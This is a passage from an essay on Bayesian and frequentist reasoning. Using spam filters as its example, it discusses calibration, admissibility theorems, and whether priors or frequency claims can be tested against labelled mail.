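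Kadane would point out that frequentists need a similar step. A confidence interval has its stated reliability over an endless series of imagined repetitions, and applying that reliability to a single study means treating the study as typical of the series. He leaves it to those who find this attractive "to explain why". His point also applies to a spam filter, because using its error rate for the next message means treating that message as typical of the test mail. But thousands more messages will arrive, and the rate can be checked against their labels. Somebody who has to act on a one-off question may have no better guide than a prior, but the need to act doesn't make the prior more accurate.

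### A good filter and a true belief

Naive Bayes filters caught most spam even though they assume that words are independent, which nobody believes. Yudkowsky concedes a similar point, that "a gigantic ad-hoc mixture of methods" won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. He attributes the need for such methods to limited computing power.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* disputes that explanation. Bayesians sometimes cite theorems which show that, under certain conditions, for any decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well. The essay points out that the proofs don't require anyone to believe the prior. A rule can also be useless even though no other rule beats it in every case. For example, no rule beats always estimating a coin's rate of heads at 50% for every coin, because nothing beats that estimate when the coin is fair, yet it ignores every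 toss.

The essay argues that we should care more about whether a method approaches the truth as data accumulate and whether its stated probabilities are accurate. Neither follows from having a sincere prior and updating it correctly. Every such Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, including those who are badly wrong. For simple problems, a prior that doesn't rule out the truth will usually lead to it eventually, but in some complicated problems, some reasonable-looking priors never do. The way to avoid those priors is to study how they perform, which is again a frequentist concern.

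A correct belief can also make a filter perform worse. Sahami and colleagues may have been right that junk came in two main kinds, but their filter got worse when they built this belief into it. Error rates measure the performance of the whole program, including its features, formulas, thresholds and training data, so a bad result doesn't identify which of these is at fault.

Some beliefs can still be tested separately from the filter. "Most junk goes out at night" is a claim about how often something happens, so anyone with sorted mail can test it by counting night-time messages in spam and ham. The count can support or refute the claim regardless of whether adding the feature improves the filter. A class prior of 20% can also be tested by counting if it means that one incoming message in five is spam. A purely personal degree of belief can't be tested this way. If someone says only that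 they were 20% sure a particular message was spam, one label can't show whether 20% was the right amount of confidence.
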